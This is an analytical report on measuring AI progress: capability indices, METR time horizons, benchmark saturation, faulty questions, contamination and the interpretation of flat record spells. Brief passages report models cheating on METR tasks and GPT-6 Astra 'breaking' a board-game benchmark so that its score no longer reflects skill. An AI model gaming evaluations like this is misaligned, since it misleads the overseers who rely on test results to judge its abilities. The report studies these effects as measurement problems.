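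Stretching or compressing one part of the scale would also spoil the fit. The two invented benchmarks from the previous section have difficulties of 140 and 160 and a slope of 0.1. Three models at 140, 150 and 160 have expected scores of 50%, 73% and 88% on the easier benchmark and 12%, 27% and 50% on the harder one. If the best model moved down to 155 and the scores stayed the same, both benchmarks would need a slope of 0.1 below 150 and 0.2 above it, but a logistic curve has only one slope. Given its assumptions, the ECI is therefore an interval scale, on which only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

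The assumptions are strong, however. One number has to describe each model's capability, and every benchmark has to follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. A benchmark must also be equally hard for old and new models of the same capability, which it isn't if the newer ones have seen the questions in training. Finally, the remaining errors should be random, because errors that shift the scores of most of the newer models in the same direction will change the shape of the trend.

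The benchmark results provide little evidence on whether the S-shape is right. Lewis cites a test in which Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and both versions accounted for about 87% of the variation. But on the logistic curve, a rise from 85% to 95% counts three times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%, while on the straight line the two rises count equally. The choice of curve probably has little effect on the long trend, because the two shapes are similar in the middle range, where scores are most informative. Lewis calls this a relatively minor issue.

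Lewis worries more that the tests change along with the models, because designers choose tasks that can separate the models of their day. From 2024 they produced many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, just as developers were introducing reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the record ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast that year. Lewis suspects that the new tests tilted the index towards the new models' particular strengths. In his rough analysis, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. He calls this far from conclusive, since the same pattern would appear if the newer tests were simply better at separating models and the ECI accounted for that correctly. Even if he is right, a single tilt in 2024 would not distort a comparison between 2025 and 2026, though later changes in the mix of tests might.

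Users' impressions offer a rough check on the size of gaps between models, and the method's estimates did not match them well. Ho and colleagues estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later step less impressive. They suggested that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the improvement less noticeable, or that there were too few results for the early models. Lewis's explanation is that the modelling assumptions largely determine the intervals. The public index now starts in 2023, so it no longer includes the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

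### Why stable rankings do not guarantee stable rates

One way to test a capability scale is to remove suspect benchmarks and see what changes. Zhu (2026) did this in *The Price of Intelligence*, a study of how fast AI of constant quality is becoming cheaper. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, fitted a scale similar to the ECI to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models, then estimated how a model's posted price depends on its capability and on the month. The effect of the month shows how much cheaper a given level of capability has become.

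Ten benchmarks connect the older models to the newer ones on Zhu's scale. Zhu checked whether models from different years scored differently on these benchmarks despite having the same estimated capability. Six of the nine benchmarks this test could cover showed such differences. Contamination, where some models had seen test questions in training, would produce this result, but models from different years also differ in other ways that might explain it.

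Zhu then refitted the scale without the six. The ranking of 496 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998, where 1 would mean an identical order. The estimated fall in prices changed more, and it also depended on how Zhu handled the uncertainty in the capability estimates. The table gives the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of the price from January 2025 to July 2026.

| Treatment of uncertain capability estimates | All ten benchmarks | Without the six | Difference |
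|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the plausible values (chosen in advance) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Uncertain estimates moved towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Estimates taken at face value | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

In the last row, removing the six benchmarks reduces the annual fall in price from 59% to 32%. In the first row, the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, running from −0.32 to 0.67, so the method Zhu chose in advance does not establish an effect. The intervals for the other two differences exclude zero.

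The ranking can survive such a change because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the models. If the gaps between the strongest models all shrink by half, the order stays the same. Lewis found that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks on the index, yet ranks would be useless for measuring the pace of progress. If a developer split one large advance into a hundred small releases, the top rank would rise by a hundred places instead of one.

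In Zhu's data, however, removing the six benchmarks changed the measured growth of capability only a little. At face value, the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all ten benchmarks and by 1.55 without the six. The relation between capability and price changed more. A model one standard deviation more capable cost about 2.7 times as much on the original scale, but only 1.6 times as much on the new one. The audit is therefore a good reason to distrust any rate that depends on the exact spacing of a scale, but it gives no direct evidence that contaminated tests have exaggerated the growth of capability.

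### Whether one dimension is enough

A single capability score makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers six benchmarks. A model of six unrelated abilities explained the correlations between answers least well. One general ability did better, and adding a specific ability for each benchmark did better still. On held-out answers, this combined structure scored 0.95 on a measure of prediction where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.90 for the general ability alone. A single score therefore captures something the benchmarks share, but it omits benchmark-specific differences that help predict a model's answers.

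The overall capability scale leaves out more about some tests than others. For each of five benchmarks, Zhu estimated models' ability from the individual questions and compared the results with the overall scale. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but for chess puzzles it was only 0.10.

A summer 2026 extension of the ECI, built outside Epoch AI, replaces the single capability score with four, one for each skill. It weights the four skills differently for each benchmark and puts the weighted sum into an S-shaped curve. Each skill's name is based on the benchmarks that depend on it most. The extension also treats groups of people as test-takers, which gives nine human reference levels, from the average person to committees of experts in a field.

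| Skill | Typical tests | Best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Science questions, FrontierMath | Probably above all human levels |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as programming projects | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on them |

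The four-skill version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-skill version. But only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a result, and at first different runs of the calculation produced different sets of skills. The analysts therefore assumed that an expert is at least as good as a generalist on every skill, and that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the one before.

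Even then, four of the ten runs produced a different solution from the other six. Both solutions have the same four skills, fit the scores equally well, and barely differ on the best models, but they give different estimates of human levels. In the minority solution, the human levels for agentic capabilities are so much lower that AI would soon pass all of them, while the best models are still below the average person in fluid intelligence. The table shows the majority solution.

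The extension is also poorly suited to detecting a plateau because it includes the assumption that releases improve, which the ECI does not. This assumption raises the estimate for a new model that has few results.

A single average can hide differences among the four skills. Suppose a model scores 150 on all four, and a year later the best model scores 150 on fluid intelligence, 160 on science, 170 on agentic tasks and 150 on legacy questions. The average has risen from 150 to 157.5, although two of the skills have not improved. The average could also stay level if a loss in one skill offset a gain in another.

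Whether the stalled skills matter depends on how a task combines them. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every evaluation assumes some theory of capability, usually without stating it. In some theories, a task requires several skills at once, and strength in one cannot make up for the lack of another. The ECI models only one ability, and the four-skill version allows strengths to compensate for weaknesses. Its analysts tried a variant in which a benchmark requires every skill, but the calculation did not converge. If real jobs are more like that variant, an index could rise for years while AI got no better at jobs that need a skill it lacks.

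### Hours as a unit

METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, a more natural unit than index points. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software-related tasks, then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, much as the ECI does. But it uses the logarithm of the human working time as each task's difficulty, rather than estimating difficulty from the models' scores. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

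Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. It should succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. It should also succeed at 67% of half-hour tasks and 80% of fifteen-minute tasks, so its 80% time horizon is fifteen minutes.

Hours are not necessarily an interval scale of capability, even though they have a true zero and two hours are twice as long as one. Lewis gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 as 719. If every extra minute were an equal step, this one update would be a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI. Measured in doublings, the update amounts to 1.3, compared with about 13 between GPT-2's two-second horizon and Opus 4.5.

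Doublings of the time horizon also fit the ECI better. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability estimates (R² = 0.85). A gain of 0.19 on their raw scale corresponds to one doubling. Steady growth in the index and exponential growth in the time horizon therefore describe the same trend, and neither is evidence that the other understates or exaggerates progress.

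Lewis suggests that human working time might grow exponentially as tasks get harder because a more able person completes the same tasks faster by a roughly constant factor. METR found, for example, that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as its other test participants on tasks from maintaining METR's code. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours only for a certain group of people. If METR timed slower people, every model's time horizon would lengthen by about the same factor, but the number of doublings between two models would not change.

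Each doubling may still not be an equal step in capability. If a long task is a chain of short steps that all have to go right, a model that fails at 10% of steps has an even chance of completing about 7 in a row, and one that fails at 5% can manage about 14. Reducing the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the number from 69 to 138. Both improvements double the time horizon, but the calculation doesn't show that they are equally large advances.

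The curve-fitting can also produce odd results. Lewis reports that if every failure by Opus 4.6 on a short task is counted as a success, the model's estimated time horizon falls by roughly a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it passes through 50% at a shorter task length. He attributes this to METR combining a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones that separates models more sharply. Combining the sets might also explain part of the 2024 acceleration in METR's results. Epoch AI regards that acceleration as consistent with the one in the ECI, but if both come partly from a switch to tests that separate models more sharply, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR's set also has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably.

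### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that needs no tasks or scoring rules. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* presents it as a way to track base models, which have been pretrained but have not had the later training that turns them into products. As a base model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. Perplexity is the number whose logarithm is that average. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens, so lower values are better.

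OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its recent models. If the logarithms are natural, the perplexities are about 2.7, about 2.5 and less than about 2.2. The models were tested on a fixed sample of the company's code that was not in their training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

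This measure would have wrongly suggested a plateau. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The ECI record rose substantially in that period, mainly because of reasoning, which does not lower a model's perplexity. The flat stretch may also be partly due to a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, since the average is taken per token. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, but thezvi doubts this.

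Equal falls in perplexity may not represent equal improvements either. One drawback Pachocki acknowledges, according to Mint's *Explained*, is that nobody knows the floor, the lowest value a model could reach. No text is completely predictable, so the log-perplexity cannot fall to zero. If the floor is 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 removed 21% of the avoidable error, and a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove 20% of what was left, so the two steps are about equal. If the floor is 0.70, the shares are 28% and 40%, so the later step is larger even though the measured fall is only half as big. Pachocki expects perplexity to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence.

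## Saturated, faulty and contaminated tests

The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%. Once the best models are close to it, their scores barely rise however much the models improve, and an index that relies on those scores flattens too. Scores can also overstate a model's ability, either because it saw the questions during training or because the software around it did part of the work.

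### How a ceiling hides progress

On the invented benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140, a model whose capability improves from 150 to 160 gains 15 percentage points. An equal improvement from 180 to 190 raises the expected score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, or from 491 to 497 correct answers on a test of 500 questions. Luck alone typically changes the gap between two such results by three or four questions, so one run of each model would not reliably show which is better.

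Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can fairly reach on a test. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) describes how scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% without cheating. Since 2024, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%, a range so narrow that the differences may be noise. Developers have stopped reporting the results.

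The next table applies MMLU's error rate to the invented benchmark, assuming that a model is marked wrong on every faulty question. The last column gives the capability an analyst unaware of the faults would infer from the curve.

| True capability | Score on a sound test | Score with 6.5% faulty questions | Capability read off the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 73.1% | 68.4% | 147.7 |
| 160 | 88.1% | 82.4% | 155.4 |
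| 170 | 95.3% | 89.1% | 161.0 |
| 180 | 98.2% | 91.8% | 164.2 |
| 190 | 99.3% | 92.9% | 165.7 |
| 200 | 99.8% | 93.3% | 166.3 |

True capability rises by ten points at every step, but the analyst would see gains of 7.7, 5.6, 3.2, 1.5 and 0.6 points. On a chart, this would look like a slowdown ending in a plateau. No model, however capable, could score above 167.

The ECI is less vulnerable to faulty questions than a single test because it draws on dozens of benchmarks, and Epoch AI rescales the scores where it knows the share of faulty questions. Undetected faults still lower the estimates, especially for the strongest models. If 6.5% of a test's questions are faulty, a model that solves 98% of the sound questions loses more than six percentage points, compared with less than one for a model that solves 10% of them.

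### Why the margin of error grows at the top

Saturation also makes estimates less precise. On a fault-free test with 500 questions and a slope of 0.1, the standard error of a model's estimated capability (the typical size of a chance error) is about 0.9 points if the capability equals the test's difficulty. It rises to 3.4 points for a model 40 points above the difficulty and 9 points for one 60 points above it. A model that answers all 500 questions correctly is very probably at least 51 points above the difficulty, but the result sets no upper limit on its capability.

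An index avoids this problem as long as some of its tests are in the middle range for the best models, but no test stays there for long. Scores on ARC-AGI rise from 10% to 90% over about 21 points of capability, and scores on WeirdML over about 55. If the record capability score keeps rising by 14 points a year, a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI is informative at the frontier for a year and a half, and one as shallow as WeirdML for almost four years. A test that separates models sharply therefore stops being informative sooner, and an index needs a steady supply of harder tests. One of these is Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score rose from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026, according to Lee.

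Epoch AI gives a model an index score only if it has at least four test scores between 10% and 90%. If hard enough tests ran out, a new model could score above 90% on nearly every test and get no index score. The record would then stay flat because the best model was not listed. Claude Fable 5.2 received an index score in November 2026, so it must have scored between 10% and 90% on at least four tests.

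### Errors in the questions and the scoring

Tests written by specialists can have far more faults than MMLU. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Such errors do little harm while models fail most of a test, and people may not notice them until models are good enough to give correct answers that contradict the answer key.

Programming tests often have faulty scoring. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real problem report from an open-source program, then runs automatic checks on the code the model writes. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of the 138 had checks that reject correct solutions. The share is probably lower in the rest of the benchmark, because faults are most likely among problems that good models keep failing. Still, at least 82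 problems were faulty, about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything might have scored only 84%. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, looked for suspicious questions without reading them first. They ranked six models from weakest to strongest and asked each one every question 20 times. A stronger model should do at least as well as a weaker one on a sound question, so they flagged a question for review if the stronger models did worse by more than chance would explain. They repeated this with three sets of models on six benchmarks. Depending on the set, they flagged 48% to 58% of the questions on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. They flagged 27% to 32% on MMLU and 4% to 8% on the mathematics benchmark MATH.

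A flag is a reason to check a question, but it does not prove that the question has an error. The threshold should catch no more than about 5% of questions by chance, so chance alone should not produce the high rates on GPQA and MMLU. But MMLU's flagged share is four or five times its known error rate, which suggests that most of its flagged questions have correct answers. On those questions, a slightly more capable model may be more likely to choose a particular wrong option. The flagged share also depends on which models are used. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, it was 4% with one set of models and 28% with another. Hu and colleagues did find specific faults in content and scoring when they inspected some of the flagged questions.

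Epoch AI launched a benchmark review programme in autumn 2026. In its newsletter, Mantell and Stewart reported in late October that the reviewers had graded one more benchmark as Verified and three as Flawed, and lacked enough information to grade four others. Only one of these eight passed, which is not encouraging, but eight benchmarks are too few to show how common faults are.

### What pushes scores up

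OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found contamination, meaning that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. If a faulty check requires a detail that isn't in the problem report, a model that has memorized the original solution may pass while a model that solves the problem properly fails.

Researchers can check for contamination by giving models a new test that closely resembles the old one. Epoch AI did this with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that came out nearly a decade ago and that models know a great deal about. It also had the models play the sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The comparison is imperfect because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. The best human players win about 95% of runs there, compared with 85% in the original. The result does not show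 how much prior knowledge helped, but Mantell and Stewart say it suggests that the scores on the original did not come solely from that knowledge.

Developers can raise scores without any leak by training models on tasks that resemble the tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an acceleration in three of the several measures it covers, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, so the fields suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. WeirdML, which tests models without external tools, showed no such acceleration. Recent training has not focused on that setting, but there is also little early data for comparison. Even real gains in mathematics and programming can exaggerate how fast models are improving at everything else.

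This kind of training can also distort comparisons between developers. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* mentions some evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are trained more aggressively for benchmarks than other models. If so, they are further behind the leading closed models than their index scores suggest.

A harness can make an even larger difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on it in September 2026, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory. The two results came out on the same day, so the difference doesn't reflect progress in the model. But on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, it would correspond to about 30 points of capability,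 or two years of growth at 14 points a year.

The higher score is a better measure of what Astra can do with good software around it, while the lower one is better for comparing models, because ARC Prize gives all of them the same standard harness. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance probably comes from harnesses, code interpreters and similar tools rather than from larger models. A composite index cannot be used to test that claim if the harnesses behind its scores have changed along with the models.

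Finally, a model may find a way around the task. In an earlier issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, Stewart says Astra found a "creative way to break" Epoch AI's board-game benchmark. Doing so takes resourcefulness, but the model's score no longer measures its skill at the game.

All these influences raise scores, so they are more likely to hide a plateau than to create a false one. They can make improving models' scores look flat only if they helped older models more than newer ones. This might happen if developers later removed test questions from their training data, or if evaluators closed a loophole that earlier models had used. Newer models would then have to improve just to match the old scores.

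### METR's task suite at its limit

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has no maximum score, but it still depends on a fixed set of tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for the strongest models more precise, but only for a short time.

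METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, a range of almost four doublings. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures from which to estimate its limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, which he remembered as 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. Saturation makes METR's estimates spread out because little data constrains the fitted curve at the long end, whereas on a conventional benchmark it bunches the best models' scores together.

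METR gave only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours". Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* places this figure at the upper edge of the benchmark's range and repeats METR's warning that measurements there are noisy. A step from 12 hours to "at least 16" could reflect almost no growth or very fast growth. Gaps in the chart are no better as evidence, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure some models late or skip them due to limited capacity.

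Marcus objects that Mythos Preview exhausted the suite only at a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room is left at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80% horizon at about four hours, well within the range of METR's tasks. If the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 95% horizon of only 50 minutes. Higher thresholds are therefore a good way to keep using an ageing test, but they are also more sensitive to faults. If one task in twenty is impossible because of a scoring mistake, even a perfect model will have trouble showing 95% reliability.

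In June 2026, METR reported three possible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating, where a model passes a task without doing it as intended: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The lowest presumably counts every cheated run as a failure and the highest counts it as a success. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of how to count cheating changes the result by as much as about a year and a half of progress.

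### The difficulty of making longer tasks

The obvious remedy is to add tasks that take people weeks. METR times tasks by paying programmers at least $50 an hour to do them, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that enough experienced programmers would agree, since many would have to leave their jobs. He estimates that tasks of up to 160 hours would extend the suite's useful life by at least a couple of years, which fits his assumption that time horizons double every six or seven months. But going from 16 hours to 160 takes a little over three doublings, and if time horizons doubled every four months, that would take barely more than a year.

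In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that, after seeing what AI agents could do in February 2026, they no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. The researcher guessed that METR's evaluation team might struggle to produce new software tasks quickly enough to measure agents' true time horizons for the rest of the year.

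Making tasks longer doesn't make them more realistic. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that the tasks are contrived. He quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, which includes automatic scoring, few limits on resources, mild penalties for mistakes and no need to deal with anyone else. He concludes that the chart shows almost nothing of substance. That goes too far on the question of whether models have stopped improving, because a rising success rate on contrived tasks is still an improvement. His criticism is stronger for long tasks. Few people work for a month without consulting anybody, so a month-long task that a computer can score may have little in common with a month of work.

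At about the same time, Astra nearly saturated a different set of tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that a model has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Because Astra came so close to the tests' upper limit, the analysts could say only that its 50% time horizon was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that models might exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even 8 minutes is above their forecast for 2028, so a saturated test can rule out a stall although it cannot measure how large the advance was.

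### METR's update of November 2026

METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November 2026. It presents evidence on public models and the skills that matter for AI research and development (R&D). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes time horizons and an index called MCI.

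The revised suite contains tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old one, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Measured on these tasks, some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker on work that required judgement.

This is good evidence that the lower bound for Mythos Preview reflected a shortage of long tasks rather than a halt in progress. If models had stopped improving at around 16 hours, they would have failed the longer tasks when these were added, and the trend would have been flat. The evidence covers only some capabilities, mainly those where a computer can check the result. It is also better evidence that growth continued than of how fast it was, because the lengths of the new tasks are estimates. If METR overestimated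 the length of all the longest tasks by a factor of two, the time horizons of the newest models would be up to twice as long as they should be. Those of older models, which depend on short tasks, would hardly change, so the trend would look steeper than it was.

### How to tell a ceiling from a stall

Epoch AI's results for Slay the Spire show that the test is nearly saturated at the base difficulty but not at the hardest. At the base difficulty, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs within six months, and Astra won 98%. Almost no further improvement is possible, so the win rate will soon be flat whether or not models keep improving. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra 17%, while the best human players win about 85%. If the next few generations of models also stayed near 20%, that would be a sign of a real stall in this skill.

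The first thing to check, then, is where the scores level off. A plateau in the middle of the range, on tasks that people can do, suggests a limit in the models, while one just below 100% suggests a problem with the test. A plateau at 84% or 93% could mean either, so it helps to compare models from different developers. If competing companies' models, trained differently, all level off within a few points of each other, a defect in the test is a likely cause. Researchers can confirm this by examining the tasks that all the models fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. If most of those tasks are sound, the models share a weakness.

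Margins of error also help distinguish a stall from a test that has run out of hard tasks. In a stall, new models fail tasks that earlier models failed, and those failures help establish an upper limit on their capability, so the intervals stay fairly narrow. When a test runs out of hard tasks, the intervals widen upward, while their lower ends stay level or rise, as happened with METR's estimates in early 2026. Central estimates that hardly change are therefore poor evidence of a plateau if their intervals are widening.

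The most direct check is to run old and new models on a harder test that none of them has seen. This will show whether models that tied at 99% on the old test differ in capability. The harness and the treatment of cheating should be the same for all of them, since either can change the result by more than a year's progress.

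## What a record that stands for months shows

Even if every test behind an index worked perfectly, its record score would stay the same on almost every day of the year, because it can rise only when a developer releases a model that scores higher than all earlier ones. If capability grows steadily by 14 points a year and a new best model comes out every seven weeks, the record will rise by about 1.9 points on each release day and stay level in between. A flat spell is evidence of slower progress only if it lasts longer than steady growth and the usual gaps between releases would explain.

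### How long records usually stand

GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and the summer of 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months.

The next table lists the records since the first reasoning models, using data from Epoch AI's trend analysis of 1 September 2026.

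| Model | Release date | ECI | Gain | Days since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | – | – |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
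| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 47 |

A lead ends as soon as another model scores higher, even if only by 0.3 points, so a single flat spell can contain several leads. A better measure of flatness is how long the record took to rise by more than one point. From o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro, it rose that much nine times, once every 65 days on average. Four of the nine waits lasted more than three months, and together they covered about 70% of the period, so anyone who looked at the chart on a random day would probably have found the record in one of those long flat spells. Growth over the whole period was still close to a straight line.

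The length of a lead also depends on how far ahead the model was at its release and how many developers are competing. GPT-4 scored 126.2, about three points above the line that Epoch AI fits through the records of that period. The line was rising by about 6 points a year, so it took half a year to reach GPT-4's level. According to The Decoder, the chart shows how much of an outlier GPT-4 was and how much fiercer competition has become since.

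GPT-4's year at the top also shows the risk of extrapolating from a flat record. Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points, so the record had hardly moved for almost twelve months. It then rose by 16 points in less than ten months, mostly because of the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1. Nothing in the record up to February 2024 would have revealed that this rise was coming. The flatness of that year is uncertain, however, because the index did not exist at the time and the 90% interval for GPT-4 is more than nine points wide.

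### August to November 2025

The first flat spell that drew wide attention began with GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025 and scores 150.0. GPT-5 Pro raised the record to 150.3 in October, and it stayed there until Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.1, on 18 November. In the 103 days before that release, the record rose 0.3 points, compared with the roughly 4 points implied by the trend.

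Other developers' models did not come close in the meantime. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.9 in September, and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 146.1 in early November. On 13 November OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which scored 149.6, slightly less than GPT-5. The case for a plateau would have looked strong that week, since even the leading developer's next model had not beaten its predecessor's score.

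Five days later Gemini 3 Pro raised the record by 2.8 points, and GPT-5.2 Pro added another 2.0 in December. Over the four months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro, the record rose by 5.1 points, compared with 4.9 on the trend line, so the flat spell left no lasting gap.

This comparison relies on hindsight, because Epoch AI fitted the line in September 2026 and the records set after the spell helped determine its slope. Nobody could have known in November 2025 that growth would return to the same line, though there was also no good evidence that it wouldn't.

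### April to August 2026

The second spell was longer. GPT-5.5 Pro set a record of 161.7 on 23 April 2026. Claude Fable 5 raised it to 162.5 on 9 June, and it was still there at the end of August. The record had gained 0.8 points in 130 days, while the trend implied a gain of about 5.

This time, the leading developers did release strong new models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 two weeks later. Four models from two companies were now within a point and a half of one another, as one would expect if they had all reached the same limit. That made the second spell better evidence of a slowdown than the first, when those developers had released little that could have beaten the record.

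But the record leaves out changes among models that score below it. The next table uses the same Epoch AI data to compare models released in spring 2026 with their summer successors. The last column shows how much the trend line would have risen between the two release dates.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Gain | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (158.7) | GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) | 2.4 | 3.0 |
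| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 (155.9) | Claude Opus 5 (161.6) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.5 Flash (154.4) | Gemini 3.7 Flash (157.1) | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark (152.6) | Muse Spark 1.2 (155.2) | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview (149.3) | Qwen 3.8 Max (156.4) | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (149.2) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (155.2) | 5.9 | 4.3 |
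| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta (149.2) | Grok 4.6 (156.2) | 7.0 | 4.5 |

All eight product lines improved, by five points on average, and five of them improved faster than the trend. Gains by the companies further back prove little about the frontier, because those companies could have been catching up with leaders who had stopped improving. The OpenAI and Anthropic results are more informative. Anthropic's Opus line improved well above the trend rate, and OpenAI's standard line slightly below it.

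The record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, was the stronger and more expensive version of GPT-5.5, and scored 3.0 points higher than the standard version. In earlier generations, the Pro version scored between 0.3 and 2.1 points higher. Epoch AI's table lists no Pro version of GPT-5.6, so it compares OpenAI's standard model from July with its premium model from April. The record may therefore have lasted partly because of which versions were on sale. It may also have lasted partly because developers had stronger models they had not released.

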